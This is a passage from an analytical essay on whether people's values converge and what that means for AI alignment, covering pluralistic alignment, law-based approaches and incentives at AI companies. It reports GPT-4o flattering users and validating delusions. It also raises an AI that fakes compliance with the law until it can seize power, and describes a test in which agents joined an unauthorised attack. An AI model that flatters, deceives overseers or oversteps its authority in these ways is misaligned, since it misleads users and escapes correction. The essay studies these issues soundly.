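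Trade also requires that people with different values still have something to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentrated power as one of the main obstacles, since a small group of rulers may include nobody with the right values. In the example of pleasure and freedom, suppose A controls 90 of the 100 units and spends them all on pleasure, while C controls 10 and spends them all on freedom. C then gets 30 out of a possible 50, and A still gets 99 out of 100. If A controls all 100 units and doesn't care what C wants, C gets nothing and has nothing to offer in exchange.

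## What depends on the answer in AI alignment?

AI companies already make smaller decisions like those of the imaginary ruler who divides up pleasure and freedom. They decide whose opinions a chatbot should reflect, whether it needs good values or only good rules, and what to do when a popular product seems bad for the people who use it. Each decision depends on a different version of the claim that people's values are nearly the same.

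### Whose values should an AI system follow?

If differences in people's values had negligible consequences, developers could give an AI system the values of almost any decent person. The weaker claim that humans are similar compared with all possible minds wouldn't justify doing so.

Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* assume that the choice matters. Developers usually train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this fits the model to the average rater and treats disagreement as noise. They describe three ways a model can account for disagreement instead. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these three ways in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) with an invented city where 50 percent of people want many more car-free streets, 30 percent want more but with exemptions, and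 20 percent want no change.

- *Overton pluralism* means showing the range of reasonable views. If a user asks whether the city should have more car-free streets, the model explains all three positions.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a chosen point of view. If a user asks the model to put people with limited mobility first, it works out what follows from that priority.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each view as often as people hold it. If a thousand users each ask for one short answer, about 500 get the first view, 300 the second and 200 the third.

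If everyone in the city agreed, there would be one view to explain and one answer to give, and few users would ask for another point of view. So a developer who uses these methods loses little if people turn out to be alike. Training for the average is riskier. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and 40 percent another, a model that learns to always give the more popular answer never gives the one the 40 percent prefer. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard training makes a model's spread of answers less like the spread of opinions among people.

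Each method still requires someone to make a choice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable views by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 25 percent, the answer would leave out the people who want to keep the streets as they are. If the minimum is too low, the model may present a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a point of view as broad as a nationality can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them. That may suit a researcher testing a survey on simulated people, but it's a strange way to advise someone who asks only once and may get one of the harmful opinions.

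The developer also has to decide which population to match. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group choose an option and 20 percent of an equally large group do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50-50 split. Comparing the model with smaller groups would reveal the mistake, but a survey will have asked fewer people in each one. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both what the model should do about disagreement and a real set of people whose judgements would show whether it had succeeded.

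The three methods also don't determine what the city should do. Half the residents want many more car-free streets, and a perfectly pluralistic chatbot can explain this to the mayor, but she still has to decide whether to close each street, and she can't split that decision in proportion to the vote.

### A fixed minimum standard

Kazeev and Phan think pluralistic alignment gives people's preferences too much authority. They argue that some very common values are harmful, and that a system that represents them all faithfully "gives bias a menu" instead of removing it. They propose a minimum standard, or "floor". The AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help within those limits, it should refuse.

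Suppose the builder asks an AI system how much to offer the clerk. In a town where everyone pays, a system that followed local preferences might suggest a sum. A system that kept to the floor would refuse and help the builder write a better application. Kazeev and Phan would let the same system write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer testimonial. It also couldn't lie for the user's own good, such as by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it.

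Above the floor, they want a lot of pluralism. The AI should adapt its language, manners and assumptions to the user. When people disagree about something like how to weigh economic growth against conservation, and no outside test shows that one side is right, it should present the range of reasonable views.

One objection is that the floor is itself a set of values, and a rather Western one. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be judged by a benchmark other than popularity. For example, facts can show that a statement is false, however many people believe it. This is a good reply to the charge that the floor is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that honesty should outweigh loyalty to a cousin when the two conflict, because we can use a benchmark for honesty only to judge who is being honest.

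The floor also seems too low to exclude some of the values that Kazeev and Phan cite as reasons for having one. They don't want AI to endorse hitting children, but they report that parents may legally do so at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate and honest AI could tell a mother about the harm hitting does. But a mother who still thinks a disobedient child deserves pain has made no factual mistake, and she may not be breaking the law where she lives. The AI would need some further value, such as concern for the child, to refuse her.

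Their proposal therefore relies on a limited version of the claim that people share values. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as an anchor to the most universal human values, and they expect people who think about it to want an accurate and honest AI. The survey of what people want from AI supports this expectation, since truthfulness was the most common request, although respondents disagreed about what truthfulness involves.

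### Good laws or good values?

A developer might avoid the dispute over values by making AI systems obey the law. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that, in the long run, it matters more for people and robots to share a law they can all accept than to share the right values.

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expected few of them to look up how each country's inhabitants answer the World Values Survey. They would want friends nearby, good things at low prices, and protection from robbery and murder. He thought people should judge robots the same way, and shouldn't care much what robots want as long as robots get it by trading under agreed rules. He allowed some exceptions, such as newcomers who crowd your favourite hiking trail or vote to change the laws you rely on.

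Rules are also easier to check than values. An auditor can find out whether a clerk handled applications in the order they arrived, but can't easily find out how much the clerk minds cheating. Values are even harder to check in an AI system that is cleverer than its auditor, because it might understand the test and give the answers the auditor hopes for.

Laws could survive even among agents who didn't care about each other. Suppose ten equally strong agents each own one unit of property. Six of them could rob the other four and end up with about 1.67 units each. But then four of the six could rob the other two, and the robbing could continue until two agents had 5 units each and neither was strong enough to rob the other. At the start, each of the six would have a one-in-three chance of ending up with 5 units and would otherwise end up with nothing. Many agents would rather keep their one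 unit and help punish anyone who starts a robbery.

That protection is incomplete. An agent that didn't mind risk would join the first robbery because it would gain on average. Other agents would have less to fear if they expected the robbing to stop after one round. If the six were AI systems and the four were humans, there would be an obvious point to stop once the humans had been robbed, and each AI system could expect to keep its 1.67 units. People would be safer in a society with many kinds of AI, all under the same laws as people, than in one clearly divided between AI systems and people.

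### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith, who doubted that people's values would converge on reflection, makes a moral case for similar rules in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. (Clippy is a nickname for the imaginary paperclip-making AI.) He imagines a group of humans who are kind and scrupulously law-abiding but want to spend their own money filling garages and warehouses with paperclips.

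Most liberals would leave paperclip-loving neighbours alone, as they would a neighbour who collects stamps or listens to awful music. Carlsmith infers that different values alone don't make someone an enemy. People fear that the paperclip-making AI will kill them and take their property, and that it will use most of the universe for something worthless. The neighbours do neither, so long as they respect other people's boundaries and remain one group among many.

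Carlsmith then supposes that they are cleverer and work harder than everyone else, and that they gradually and honestly acquire most of the world's wealth. They never hurt anyone, and other people keep plenty of room for their own projects, but paperclips take up most of the future. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the violence that people may use against an invader.

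The neighbours in the example are misaligned with Carlsmith in that they bring about a future he strongly disvalues, yet he could live peacefully beside them. The word "misaligned" can easily obscure this distinction. Someone who cares mainly about safety and a decent life could accept this outcome, but someone who cares about what happens in distant galaxies couldn't, and laws against murder and theft wouldn't prevent it.

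Carlsmith doesn't think such rules are enough for a good future. People could respect property and hold fair elections while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. These things will last only if someone who values them has enough power to preserve them. He also thinks that AI systems with different values may deserve protection and some influence under the rules, at least if their interests matter morally. He excludes systems that want to torture or enslave others.

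### When one party can ignore the law

Both arguments are strongest when no party is powerful enough to ignore the others. In the ten-agent example, the law holds because a stronger group could punish any group that breaks it. If one agent had more than half the power, it could take everything in a single round, and no coalition could punish it.

Hanson thought people could live under the same law as robots vastly more capable than they are, provided the robots also used that law to keep the peace among themselves. His supporters add that today's AI systems might want to protect the weak because newer systems will outclass them too. Similarly, one reason working people don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80 may be that they expect to be old themselves.

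Critics reply that an AI system with harmful goals could obey the law for years while it gained power and trust, then break it once nobody could stop it. They add that AI systems could keep the law among themselves but stop applying it to humans, who would have little left to trade or threaten with. The example of the pensioners also depends on people's concern for their parents, so it doesn't reliably show what selfish agents would do.

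Carlsmith thinks that in the kind of future Yudkowsky fears, only force and ethics get agents to respect boundaries. If so, an agent that can't be forced will respect other people's boundaries only if its values lead it to. Carlsmith expects there may be important earlier stages at which humans and AI systems are close enough in power for tolerance to benefit both.

Someone who prefers law to values therefore needs the version of the claim in which differences in values explain little of how agents behave, at least while enforcement works. The diplomats in New York are good evidence for it. But when they could ignore the parking laws, their parking depended a good deal on the norms they had brought from home.

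### The chatbot that flattered its users

Another practical dispute is whether AI companies' incentives matter more than their employees' values. If incentives matter more, hiring conscientious researchers will achieve little unless the company's incentives also change.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people absurdly. It told a user who mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential. More seriously, it also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

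OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

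Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which puts more weight on commercial pressure. By that spring, OpenAI had come to treat how often people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success, and users who tried the new version were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but the company prioritized the measurements.

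So at least some staff had noticed the problem and cared about it, and the company released the model anyway. That fits the view that incentives matter more than staff's values, but it is weak evidence alone, because the decision-makers may have believed that an update users liked would be good for users. OpenAI also reversed the decision within days, after its most vocal users complained.

The company's later decisions are more informative, because by then it knew about the danger. It went back to a version from March, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that one too flattering as well, because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the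 safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

But OpenAI made GPT-5 safer, although this made it somewhat less popular, and later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from users who were attached to it. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o every day. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over users' deaths by then, so its caution could have come from conscience, incentives or both.

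Comparing OpenAI with another company would help, since it would hold some of the commercial pressure constant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for flattery in 2022. This suggests that companies in the same industry can make different choices, although the two may have had different customers as well as different values. Within OpenAI, the outcome may have depended mostly on a few senior people. A director who trusted the testers over the measurements could have stopped the release even if the company's incentives had stayed the same, just as one director could decide whether to keep the audit department.

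The users' values are also hard to infer from this episode. People who pressed the thumbs-up button on a flattering answer might have said in a survey that they wanted the truth. OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The company later let users choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly", which is a kind of steerable pluralism. This works well for someone who dislikes small talk, but a person losing touch with reality may well choose the version that agrees with them.

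### Changing the companies too

If incentives are the problem, aligning a model with its owner's intentions could make things worse, because the model will be more effective at doing what the incentives reward. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. The "stack" is the set of layers between a person and the economy, such as an app, the company that owns it and the market that values the company.

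They argue that what people care about is measured more crudely at each layer, from the app to the company to the market. A user may want meaningful connection, but the app records how long she spends on it, the company counts her as a daily active user, and the market responds to quarterly revenue. None of these measures shows whether she made a friend or spent the night scrolling. The same can happen to a shared goal. Parents and voters may want schools to produce creative citizens, but if the only published measure is test scores, they end up arguing about how to raise test scores.

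As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*. A record of preferences shows only that someone chose work over family. A thick model would also include the reason, so that an institution could distinguish ambition from pressure from an employer. It would separate values, such as love or responsibility, from addictions and passing fads, and show how one value supports another. If a user asked about health, an AI assistant might find out that she wanted energy and joy more than the longest possible life.

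Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also say that the approach imposes no particular vision of the good life, but that will be hard to achieve. For example, the people who protested against the end of GPT-4o might have said they had lost a friend. A thick model would have to count their attachment as love, dependence, or some of each, and many of them would deny that they were dependent.

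Better information about values may also change little if nobody has a reason to act on it. OpenAI's testers had already noticed a problem that the feedback buttons had missed, and the company released the update anyway. A thick model might have given their objection more weight by making it measurable. Without that, a regulator, a court or a more scrupulous director would have had to insist on it. The proposal aims to change institutions as well as models, and it makes most sense if most people's values are fairly decent but incentives distort them as they pass up through institutions. If Kazeev and Phan are right that values and institutions keep each other in place, a more faithful record of people's values would sometimes preserve the problem.

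### Can copies of an AI system test the claim?

Researchers can use AI systems to approximate an experiment that is impossible with people, in which many individuals with exactly the same conscience are put into different situations. Copies of one model start with the same trained dispositions. If they behave differently, the cause must be something else, such as their instructions, what they have read since they started, or randomness in how they produce text.

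A researcher could give one copy of a model a chance to break a rule, repeat this many times, and then give the same chance to copies that can communicate. Suppose 2 percent break the rule when alone and 40 percent do so in groups. The 38-percentage-point increase would be a group effect, because the dispositions didn't change. Repeating the experiment with a differently trained model would show how much dispositions matter. If 10 percent of the second model's copies broke the rule alone and 48 percent did so in groups, changing the model would raise the rate by only 8 points in each condition. If the figures were 2 and 3 percent, training would have removed nearly all of the group effect, and it would be misleading to say that the group mattered more than the dispositions.

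The researcher would need to compare the share of agents that break the rule, not just whether any do, because in a large enough group at least one almost certainly will, even if the agents never communicate.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company during a test in July. If all the agents ran the same model, the 700 didn't start out with worse dispositions than the other 500. But the incident wasn't a controlled experiment, so we don't know how many of the agents would have attacked if each had been working alone. We would need that number to know how much the group contributed.

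This is at most indirect evidence about humans. AI agents learn from human writing and may have picked up some human habits, but they don't fear losing their friends, and developers can change a model's dispositions between versions. Identical agents also lack the differences in conscience that we most want to measure. Suppose the clerks' moral costs vary around 100, as before, while a set of AI copies all have a moral cost of exactly 100. If the net gain from a bribe rises from 90 to 110, the share of clerks who take it rises from 37 to 63 percent, but the share of copies rises from none to all. The situation seems to determine everything among the copies because their consciences are identical. Their behavior doesn't show that human consciences hardly matter, since 37 percent of the clerks would still refuse at the higher gain.
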